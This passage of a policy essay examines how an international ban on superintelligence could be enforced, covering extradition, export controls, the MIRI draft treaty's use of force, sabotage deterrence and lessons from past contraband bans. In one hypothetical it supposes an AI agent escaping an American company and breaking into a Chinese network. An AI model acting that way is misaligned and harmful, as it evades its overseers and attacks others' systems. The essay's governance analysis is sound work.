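The reply gives a reason to accept some risk of abuse, but it does not show how a country would contain that risk. Legislators could help limit it by requiring warrants for searches, publishing yearly figures on inspections and making the agency's powers expire unless they voted to renew them. A researcher could also challenge his place on a watch list before a judge. These safeguards depend on courts that can rule against the government, which the United States and most of Europe have and China does not.

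## What can a state do about offenders in another country?

An American search warrant has no force in Malaysia or China, because a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, set out this rule in 1927 in a case about a collision at sea. A French steamer, the *Lotus*, had sunk a Turkish ship the year before, killing eight people. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested the French officer on watch and later convicted him. France objected, but the court ruled that Turkey could apply its criminal law to something that happened outside its territory.

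Congress could make it a crime to train a banned model anywhere in the world. It would have to state explicitly that the law applies abroad, because American courts otherwise assume that a law applies only within the United States. Officers would still have to wait until the developer entered the United States or another government helped them.

Some officers have had suspects abducted abroad instead of waiting for extradition. Men paid by the Drug Enforcement Administration kidnapped a Mexican doctor in Mexico, and in *United States v. Alvarez-Machain* (1992) the Supreme Court let prosecutors try him. Mexico protested, and the trial judge later acquitted him.

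Searching a foreign computer remotely raises the same problem. In 2000 FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview, recorded their passwords and used them to copy files from servers in Russia. An American judge admitted the files as evidence, but Russia's security service opened a criminal case against one of the agents. The FBI has a safer route if an American cloud company controls the data, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires the company to hand it over in response to a valid warrant, even if the server is abroad.

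### Evidence and extradition

Under a mutual legal assistance treaty, two states agree to collect evidence for each other. The local police carry out the search under their own law. The process is lawful but slow, and a presidential review group found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests. In that time, a group with 1,000 H100s could complete about ten of the training runs that the MIRI draft forbids.

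Extradition usually requires dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both states. In May 2000 a computer virus called the Love Bug spread around the world from the Philippines and caused damage estimated in the billions of dollars. Investigators quickly identified a suspect, Onel de Guzman. But Philippine law did not yet cover what he had done, so prosecutors dropped the case and he could not be extradited to the United States. The Philippines passed a law against hacking that June, too late to apply to him.

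If only one country bans a system, its prosecutors can sometimes still seek extradition for an offence that both countries recognise. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran. Canada had no matching sanctions on Iran, but a Canadian judge ruled in 2020 that the alleged conduct would amount to fraud, which is a crime in both countries. A developer who lied to get chips could face extradition on the same basis, though one who rented them openly probably could not.

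Many states, including China, do not extradite their own citizens, and the United States and China have no extradition treaty. Prosecutors can still wait for a suspect to travel. Roman Seleznev, a Russian who stole credit-card numbers, was safe from American prosecutors while he stayed in Russia, but in 2014 he took a holiday in the Maldives. The authorities there handed him to American agents, and a court in Seattle later sentenced him to 27 years in prison.

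Such arrests can have drawbacks. China detained two Canadians days after Meng's arrest and held them for nearly three years, until she went home under a deal with American prosecutors. Seleznev returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange in 2024. AI researchers who already need their government's permission to travel would also be harder to catch this way.

### Controlling chips and money from a distance

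American export law covers many goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a licence for a chip made in Taiwan if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. When BIS tightened this rule against Huawei in 2020, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying the company.

Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that, before November 2026, exporting advanced AI chips already required a licence if they were going to one of about 40 countries, or to a company anywhere with its headquarters or parent in China or another restricted country. The new rule on remote use also covers chips after delivery. If a foreign data centre later starts providing a Chinese company with more computing power than the limit, its owner or operator needs permission from BIS, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote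 Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Data centres that share work count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting a job between them. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre refuses to supply information about its customers, BIS will presume that the exporter knows of a forbidden use.

A ban could use the same method, with a limit based on the size of the training run instead of the customer's nationality. But BIS has no officers inside these data centres. It gives operators that already serve restricted companies 90 days to get a licence or face limits on future exports, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. That threat is serious for a company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia, but it may not deter a developer who needs only one month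 with chips already in place.

Financial sanctions have similar limits. The US Treasury can freeze a developer's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with him, and foreign banks often cut him off too because they need access to dollars. In 2019 the Treasury sanctioned Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of a Russian hacking group, and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest. Five years later he was still at large. Sanctions would make it harder for a developer to rent chips or sell access to a model, but would do little to stop him giving the model away.

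### Stopping a shipment at sea

A ship on the high seas is normally under the sole authority of the state whose flag it flies. Other navies may board it without that state's consent only in a few cases, such as piracy or when the ship has no nationality. In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded the *So San*, which was flying no flag, and found 15 Scud missiles hidden under bags of cement. Yemen had bought them from North Korea, and the United States let the ship go because it had no legal ground to seize the missiles.

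President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative the following year, and more than 100 states have since endorsed it. Members promise to use their existing legal powers against shipments of weapons of mass destruction, for example by searching ships in their own ports, and to consider letting other members board ships under their flags. The initiative is not a treaty and adds nothing to those powers. The United States has also signed boarding agreements with 11 states, including Liberia and Panama, where many owners register their ships. Under the Liberian agreement, American officers may board a ship if Liberia does not reply to their request within two hours.

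The initiative does not cover AI chips, so its members would have to extend it or make a separate arrangement. They would still face the *So San* problem if the chips were legal in both the selling and the buying country, because consent to board a ship does not make its cargo illegal. China has never joined and has questioned whether the initiative is lawful. Chips are also light enough to send by air, as Hsu did with his first shipment, so customs checks at airports would probably matter more than naval patrols.

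### A banned model trained where it is legal

Suppose Congress has made it a crime to train a model anywhere in the world using more than 10²⁴ operations. A foreign developer rents 1,000 H100s in a country with no such law and trains such a model in a month.

If American investigators learn of the plan in time, they can try to block the supply of chips. A thousand H100s exceed the limit in the new BIS rule, so the data centre would need a licence if the developer's parent company were Chinese, but not if it were French. Congress could close this gap by requiring a licence to supply chips for any forbidden training run.

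If the host country has not banned the training, its police have no offence to investigate when the training starts. Its government could still close the site for another reason, such as fraud or an illegal power connection, but it would have no obligation to the United States to do so. Extradition would fail because, as in the Love Bug case, the conduct was not a crime in the country where it took place. A new law would not normally apply to a run that had already finished.

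The developer could be arrested if he visited the United States, or any third country that had adopted the same ban and had an extradition treaty with Washington. Each country that joined the ban would leave him fewer places to travel safely. In the meantime, Washington could impose sanctions and punish Americans who used or hosted his model, but it could not get the weights back.

The United States could more easily pursue an American developer abroad than a foreign one, because states can regulate what their citizens do in other countries. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security barred Americans from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence, and many American engineers in China stopped work or left their jobs.

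The United Nations Security Council could fill the legal gap. Its Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to make it a crime for private groups to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution on AI would give police almost everywhere an offence to investigate, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain could each veto it. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could explore making it a crime against humanity to try deliberately to build a superintelligence. The International Criminal Court prosecutes such crimes, but it has no police of its own, and neither the United States nor China is a member.

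How many of these tools would work depends mainly on the government of the country where the offender is.

| What the agency needs | Private offender, cooperative state | Private offender, state that shelters him | Project run by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Searches by local police | Informants, records held in other countries | Intelligence services |
| The suspect | Local trial or extradition | Arrest when he travels | Rarely possible; senior leaders have immunity while in office |
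| The chips | Seizure by local police | Export controls | Export controls, sabotage or military force |
| Pressure on the government | Rarely needed | Sanctions, trade restrictions | Sanctions, deterrence |

Police methods work well when the host state cooperates, and they can still inconvenience an offender whom it protects. But if the host state runs the project itself, its police answer to the offender, and other states are left with diplomacy, economic pressure, deterrence and force.

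### Protective actions in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft treaty allows members to use force. A member may take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or is about to. These actions include hacking a project to sabotage it, seizing its chips and bombing its data centres. Members may take them against states that never signed the treaty as well as against other members.

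The draft requires a state to try milder measures first, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in an emergency. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state may not use it to take territory or change a government. The state must also explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. The Executive Council reviews each action, and other members agree not to retaliate if it meets these conditions.

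The legal basis for using force is weak. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an "armed attack", and training a model is not one. Some lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but a training run that might lead to a dangerous system is a much more distant threat. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned it. A treaty also can't take away the rights of a state that hasn't joined it.

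Scher and colleagues reply that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty says, so it is better to write down when force is acceptable and how others will review its use. This is a reasonable argument for rules, but it does not make the strikes lawful.

A state could also attack the wrong place. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that officials had linked to chemical weapons, partly because of a soil sample. The evidence later looked much weaker. Data centres are easier to misjudge, because legal and forbidden ones can contain the same machines. The council's review would come after the strike, and the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.

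The most serious objection to military strikes is the risk of escalation. The draft cites Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. A strike on a Chinese or American data centre could start a war between nuclear powers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that governments would rarely defy a ban. In their view, a government that understood the danger would not want to build something that would kill its own people, and a leader who disagreed would probably not risk defying a coalition of great powers that had clearly threatened to respond. If one did, they think preventing human extinction would justify limited military action, or even war if the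 other side escalated.

Their argument depends on leaders agreeing that superintelligence would kill everyone. They acknowledge that a government might gamble if it saw a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. North Korea has avoided using its nuclear weapons, as they point out, but it accepted years of sanctions to build them. They cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as evidence that limited force is an established method. Official American estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years, so a ban lasting decades might require repeated strikes.

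### Leaving the treaty

A member could withdraw from the MIRI treaty with 12 months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. During that year it would have to hand over or permanently disable its large sets of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, it would still be subject to protective actions.

A government that was leaving in order to build a superintelligence would have every reason to refuse. With 100,000 H100s running all year at the speed assumed earlier, it could perform

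10⁵ × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations

That is more than a thousand times the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a bomb, in 2006.

They describe some stronger options that the draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or they could require several states to approve each chip's continued operation. They could also put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if a member withdrew. These measures would depend less on the goodwill of the withdrawing state. But the United States and China would each have to give its rival control over computers that its economy relied on, and a fault or a hacker might trigger the switches.

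### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain one another without a treaty, by threatening sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes this case and calls the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the state would hold back because it expected this.

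The attacks might start with hacking that quietly spoiled a training run and escalate to strikes on data centres or, as IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes, on their power supplies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the threat alone might lead countries to police themselves. A government that feared an attack would have reason to stop its companies from provoking one.

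The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which would be obvious. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, so it must know how close the rival is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* identifies this requirement as a weakness. Satellites can detect a large building but not a better algorithm found by the researchers inside.

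A simple model shows why it would be hard to agree on a red line. A state gains from an attack if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the rival will succeed if left alone, *q* the chance that the attack will stop it, *L* the loss if it succeeds, and *C* the cost of attacking, including the risk of war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *C* is a tenth of *L* and an attack has a 50 per cent chance of working. The state should then attack if *p* is above 20 per cent. A government that put the figure at 10 per cent would wait, while one that put it at 30 per cent would strike. The country running the project would have to guess which kind of government it faced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the scheme works only if the main powers believe that going ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation.

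A state may also be unsure who carried out an attack, or whether one happened at all. Faults often interrupt large training runs, so minor sabotage could be mistaken for an ordinary fault, or the reverse. Hackers can also imitate one another. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained false clues pointing to North Korea, but American and British officials later blamed Russian military intelligence. For such reasons, Wildeford doubts in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the idea describes how states would behave.

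MAIM has no clear legal authority either. States may take some otherwise unlawful measures in response to another state's breach of international law, but training a powerful model is not a breach unless a treaty prohibits it.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal against its critics. It argues that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and that states would probably threaten sabotage, so the practical task is to make those threats less dangerous. The original paper suggests that states agree in advance on what would provoke each level of response, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens in them. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that deterrence carries a serious risk of escalation, but adds that an unrestrained race raises the same risk. It also expects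 deterrence to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep making dangerous projects easier, though the delay could leave more time for safety research.

These replies are fairly persuasive for large state projects, which rivals are likely to watch closely anyway. But states that let each other inspect their data centres would already have one of the hardest parts of a treaty in place. The threat also does not help find a private group with 1,000 rented chips, unless the group's own government looks for it.

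### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China would both have to take part in any serious international ban, and so far they have agreed only to talk. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on AI, whose next meeting was due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which match closely except that Washington calls AI "Super Intelligence". Both governments say they will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

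On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel could reduce the danger of mistaken attribution. For example, if an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese network, Washington could use the channel to explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack.

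Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). But the meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. On the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

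Neither the US nor China is known to have announced anything since September that would help enforce a ban on AI. They have no joint inspections, shared criminal offence or arrangement for handing over suspects. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures against the main new enforcement measure, the BIS rule on remote use. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) describes how the two countries cooperate on drugs, illegal migration and online fraud, so police cooperation is possible where both want the same people caught.

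### Would a ban in one country only move development abroad?

One of the most common objections to a national ban is that companies would leave or foreign rivals would take their place. Some advocates of a ban accept much of this. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour of ControlAI, the campaign group behind the British bill, concede that American companies could move their work to countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and that stopping American companies everywhere would still leave Chinese ones.

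They nevertheless think that a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does. In their view nobody could control such a system, so a government that prevents one at home protects itself, whatever other countries do. They oppose unilateral bans on what they call precursors, such as chips, data centres and existing AI systems. These have military, scientific and economic uses, so a country that gave them up on its own would weaken itself and have to trust its rivals to follow.

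For precursors, Leahy and Alfour want an international agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined. Countries that broke it would face penalties ranging from export controls to trade embargoes. No country would have to go first, but a high threshold for entry into force can delay an agreement indefinitely. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, requires 44 named states to ratify it and has still not entered into force.

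The distinction makes sense as strategy but creates an enforcement problem. A country that followed this advice would start with the hardest part of the ban to prosecute and wait for other countries before adopting the limits easiest to check. It could partly solve this problem by requiring companies to report large training runs, which would cost them much less than a ban on data centres.

A company that moved abroad to escape a ban would still need chips, which BIS can refuse to license for export, and its American staff could still face prosecution at home. Moving would also take time, and some employees would not go. But these obstacles would barely slow a Chinese company that already had its own staff and chips. Scher and colleagues estimated that such a company would catch up in about six months. They thought an agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere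 might last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up.

A national ban could still be worth having if an American company would otherwise be the first to build an uncontrollable system. It would also give the United States a working law and agency to offer as a model in negotiations. But it could not stop developers in other countries from building superintelligence, and the United States would give up some of its lead while it waited for those countries to join.

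## What does the policing of other contraband show?

Governments have banned many other things that people wanted to make, sell or keep, with results ranging from near-elimination to obvious failure. Much of the difference comes from how bulky and traceable the goods are, how many people can supply them, how many want them, and whether they can be copied for free. The harm a single uncaught offender can do also matters, so catching most offenders achieves a good deal against bootlegging but may not be enough against nuclear smuggling.

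### Alcohol

From January 1920 to December 1933, the US Constitution prohibited making, selling or transporting alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. Few sales were legal, so economists have to infer how much people drank. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime, which tend to rise with heavy drinking. They estimated that consumption first fell to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60 or 70 per cent within several years.

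On those figures, Americans were drinking about a third less in the later years of the ban than before it. But consumption barely changed just after repeal, so by then something other than the law may have been keeping it down. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that the ban had a modest effect and may even have increased drinking. *Skeptic*'s *Did Prohibition Really Work?* argues instead that Prohibition changed the country's habits so much that people kept drinking less long after it ended. Either explanation is consistent with the lack of change after repeal in 1933.

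Prohibition was difficult to enforce because almost anyone could become a supplier. A still is simple to build, and sugar was legal. The federal government began with only about 1,500 agents for 106 million people. It also gave up the tax on alcohol, and bootleggers used some of their profits to bribe police.

The ban also changed what people drank. *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the price of beer rose by more than 700 per cent but that of spirits by only 270 per cent, so the price of beer relative to spirits more than doubled. Beer is harder to hide because it takes up far more room for the same amount of alcohol, so suppliers switched to spirits. A ban that counted AI chips would create a similar incentive to get more capability out of fewer of them.

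### Cocaine and opium

Cocaine production and seizures both reached record levels in 2024. Producers made about 4,100 tonnes that year, four times as much as a decade earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global trade in cocaine methamphetamine is booming* (2026). *Cocaine manufacture and seizures*, from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, finds that the two rose almost in step between 2005 and 2024, with a correlation of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match).

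A trafficker can make up for seizures by sending more:

amount shipped = amount delivered ÷ (1 − share seized)

If police seize half of what a cocaine trafficker ships, he has to send two kilograms to deliver one. Suppose a kilogram costs him $2,000 in South America and sells for $30,000 in Europe. The seizures would add only $2,000 to the cost of each kilogram that arrived, leaving plenty of profit.

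Using figures up to 2021, UNODC reported that cocaine seizures had grown faster than production and had contained supply to some extent, as ThePrint noted. But its latest assessment, *Global cocaine market*, estimates that the amount left after seizures could have quadrupled between 2015 and 2024.

European prices support this estimate. If police had made cocaine scarce, dealers would probably have charged more or diluted it. *Cocaine* (2026), from the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA), reports that the retail price has fallen over the past decade, while purity in 2024 was 44 per cent above its 2014 level. Even if the price had not changed, the increase in purity would have made a gram of pure cocaine 31 per cent cheaper.

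Police made some routes less attractive to cocaine traffickers. The weight of cocaine seized in Belgium fell by 64 per cent in 2024, partly because of tougher checks at large ports. But the number of seizures across the EU rose, and traffickers moved to smaller ports in France, Portugal and Spain.

Opium production, by contrast, has fallen sharply. The Taliban government began enforcing a ban on production in 2022, and Afghan output fell by 95 per cent in 2023, a UNODC researcher said in the United Nations' *A special event on the presentation of the 2026 World Drug Report* (2026). UNODC's *List of findings* puts world production in 2025 at 2,100 tonnes, still more than 70 per cent below its 2022 level. Poppies grow in open fields, where officials can see them, and the Taliban controlled the land. The farmers had few other ways to earn as much and could not vote the Taliban out.

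Yet the share of the world's population using opiates was the same in 2024 as in 2023, at 0.57 per cent. Traders had stockpiles, which UNODC expected to last until the end of 2026. UNODC now fears that dealers will replace heroin with nitazenes, synthetic opioids that are made without poppies and are sometimes stronger than fentanyl.

A government that controlled its territory could close large data centres much as the Taliban closed poppy fields. Models already trained would remain available, like opium stockpiled before a ban, but using them would not deplete them. A method for training powerful models on scattered or ordinary computers would move training out of officials' sight, much as nitazenes, which are synthetic opioids, can replace heroin without the need for poppy fields.

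### Nuclear material and the Khan network

States have had much more success in controlling the materials for nuclear bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has recorded 4,626 incidents of material escaping official control from 1993 to 2025, of which 359 were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Most of the material came from industrial or medical equipment. When police seized weapons-usable material, they usually found only grams, and the last seizure measured in kilograms was in 1994.

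The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a rough measure of what a first bomb requires. Few sites can make this material, states guard them closely, and hardly anyone wants to buy it. Radiation detectors at borders can also pick up some smuggled material.

The database cannot show how much smuggling went undetected. States report to it voluntarily, and the number of successful sales is unknown. Some seized samples appeared to come from larger stocks, according to the IAEA's *ITDB factsheet 2019* (2019). Annual totals also depend on when governments send their reports. IAEA (2025) counted 147 incidents for 2024, three of them probably linked to trafficking or malicious use. The total for 2025 was 236, but the agency attributed the increase to late reports of older incidents.

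Transport is a weak point for nuclear material, as it is for chips. About 400 of the 730 thefts or attempted thefts in the database happened during authorised transport, and in more than 59 per cent of those cases the material has not been recovered, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Companies and hospitals send about 20 million such shipments a year, so the recorded losses are a tiny fraction of the trade. This is encouraging for a ban that would leave most chips in lawful use, although many companies have a use for chips, unlike radioactive material, which few thieves can use.

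The database also tracks material rather than equipment or designs, so it largely misses the most damaging known case of nuclear trafficking. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch firm that supplied a European uranium-enrichment company. He took back to Pakistan designs for centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the uranium needed for a bomb from the rest. He helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons, and then he and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

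The network bought parts from ordinary engineering companies in several countries. The owners of one factory in Malaysia, which made thousands of centrifuge components, said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Meanwhile, American and British intelligence services got informants inside the network and learned of a shipment to Libya. In October 2003 the German owners of the *BBC China*, the ship carrying it, agreed to divert the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts. The officials missed another container, which reached Libya the following March.

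Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear programme. The seizure gave American and British negotiators evidence that Libya could not easily deny, but Libya had approached them seven months before the seizure and badly wanted relief from sanctions. So the seizure probably hastened the decision more than it caused it.

Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept him under house arrest for five years but never let foreign investigators question him directly. The intelligence services had broken up his network and helped to disarm Libya, but this had taken more than a decade, and by then Iran and North Korea already had the technology.

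The network also sold files. Swiss investigators found nuclear-weapon designs on computers belonging to the Tinners, a family of engineers who had worked with Khan. The Swiss government destroyed its copies but could not know whether the Tinners' customers or partners had others. Even with a design, a buyer was still far from having a bomb, because building one required enriched uranium.

### The Soviet biological-weapons programme

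The Soviet Union hid a far larger enterprise than Khan's. It was one of the three depositary states of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned the development and production of biological weapons since 1975 but does not provide for routine inspections. Shortly before the treaty took effect, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian pharmaceutical organisation whose scientists worked on turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons.

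In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but they could not prove it from abroad, and some respected scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. When a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was able to visit in 1992, it found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

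By then a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain. His account in 1989 convinced the British and American governments that the programme was much bigger than they had thought. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect, but Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

This history is a warning about relying on informants. Former officials have said that Biopreparat alone employed around 30,000 people. By the formula used earlier for whistleblowers, even if each of them had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the programme, the chance that at least one would do so was

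1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

In fact, it took 14 years for a senior insider to come forward. The formula assumes that people decide independently, but the Soviet state watched its scientists, restricted their travel and told many of them only what they needed to know. Some believed that the United States was cheating too. A government running a secret AI project could control its staff in the same ways.

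The other signatories gained very little from the treaty. It made the work shameful enough to hide but did not stop it, and Moscow faced almost no penalty. A large AI project would at least be harder to hide than a weapons laboratory, which can look like a vaccine plant and needs little electricity.

### CFC-11 and the evidence in the air

Scientists caught another group of treaty violators without an informant and without knowing who they were. Manufacturers used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam until scientists found that it destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, required almost all countries to stop producing it by 2010. Old foam and refrigerators kept leaking the gas, but scientists expected the amount in the air to fall steadily as sunlight broke it down.

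Researchers can work out how much CFC-11 the world releases from how fast the total changes:

emissions = amount destroyed in the year + change in the total amount

Suppose sunlight destroys 110,000 tonnes of the gas a year and the total falls by 55,000. Emissions must then be 55,000 tonnes. If the total falls by only 42,000 tonnes, emissions must have risen to 68,000. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the actual decline had slowed by half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again.

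Another team found roughly where the CFC-11 was coming from. Monitoring stations on Jeju, in South Korea, and Hateruma, a small Japanese island, recorded higher concentrations when the wind blew from eastern China. The team used weather models to trace the air back and attributed 40 to 60 per cent of the worldwide increase in emissions to that region, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap.

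The Chinese authorities inspected factories, closed illegal production sites and prosecuted some offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen close to their earlier level. The treaty's members had detected and mostly stopped a secret industry, although they never fully explained where the rest of the increase came from.

The crackdown on CFC-11 depended on two things that a ban on AI might lack. First, the gas escapes into air that anybody can sample, even in another country, while training a model releases nothing comparable. Second, once the evidence was public, the Chinese government chose to act against companies it had no strong reason to protect. Legal substitutes for CFC-11 existed, so closing the factories cost the country little. The government might be much slower to close an AI project that promised military power.

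The response was also slow. About six years passed between the first increase in emissions and Montzka's paper. That delay was tolerable because ozone damage builds up over decades, but a prohibited training run can finish in a month.

### Encryption software and gun designs

Unlike these goods, software can be copied for free. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, finished a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). A friend posted it online, and people outside the United States soon had copies. Export rules that Daniel Bernstein later challenged in court required a licence to send it abroad, so in 1993 customs investigators began to examine whether Zimmermann had exported it illegally.

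The investigation lasted three years. In January 1996 prosecutors announced that they would not charge him and gave no reason. By then PGP was in use around the world. MIT Press had printed the source code as a book, since the government had not treated printed books like software. Volunteers abroad later scanned the printed pages of a newer version to rebuild the program.

The government lost control of the file, but its rules did restrain companies for a while. American firms that wanted to sell software abroad weakened its encryption, typically to keys of 40 bits. There are about a trillion such keys, few enough for a computer network to try them all. In 1995 a French student broke one in eight days using idle time on about 120 computers. Intelligence agencies could presumably do so much faster. The weaker encryption also gave foreign customers less protection against criminals. The government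 largely abandoned the restrictions in 2000.

Gun designs followed a similar path. In May 2013 an American group called Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. Within days the State Department told the group to take the files down, and it did. By then people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times, and other sites had copies. Lawsuits over whether the group could repost them went on for years, but mattered little to anyone who already had the files.

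The Australian state of New South Wales has gone further. Since 2015 it has been a crime there to possess digital plans for printing a gun, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. The law lets police act before anyone prints a gun, but they still have to find out who has the file. Most cases are likely to begin with a physical object, such as a parcel or a printed gun. Printed pistols also need ammunition, and many of the more reliable designs need metal parts, so investigators can watch the trade in both.

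In both cases the state could influence firms with customers and addresses, but it could not recall a file that people wanted. The same will probably be true of the British offence for image generators.

### Where AI fits

The table compares these cases with the four things that an agency policing an AI ban could look for.

| Target | Bulk and traces | Possible suppliers | Demand | Free copies? | Harm if one offender succeeds |
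|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Bulky, but easy to make locally | Millions | Very large | No | Small |
| Cocaine and opium | Compact drugs; visible fields | Many | Large | No | Small |
| Bomb material and centrifuges | Detectable material; parts that look industrial | Few | A few states | Only of the designs | Possibly enormous |
| Soviet biological weapons | Laboratories that look civilian | One state | That state | Germs multiply cheaply | Possibly enormous |
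| CFC-11 | Measurable in the air | A few factories | Moderate, with substitutes | No | Small, but builds up |
| Encryption software | Almost none | A single programmer | Large | Yes | Disputed |
| Gun-design files | Almost none until someone prints a gun | A few designers | Modest | Yes | Serious but local |
| AI: people | Jobs, publications, travel | Perhaps a few hundred critical staff | Very large | Knowledge spreads through teaching | Depends on their equipment |
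| AI: chips | Small, but with sales records | A handful of makers | Very large, mostly lawful | No | Small for one chip, serious for thousands |
| AI: facilities | Conspicuous only when large | Many owners | Very large, mostly lawful | No | Possibly enormous |
| AI: files | Almost none until someone runs the model | Few at first, then anyone | Large | Yes | Depends on the model; hard to reverse |

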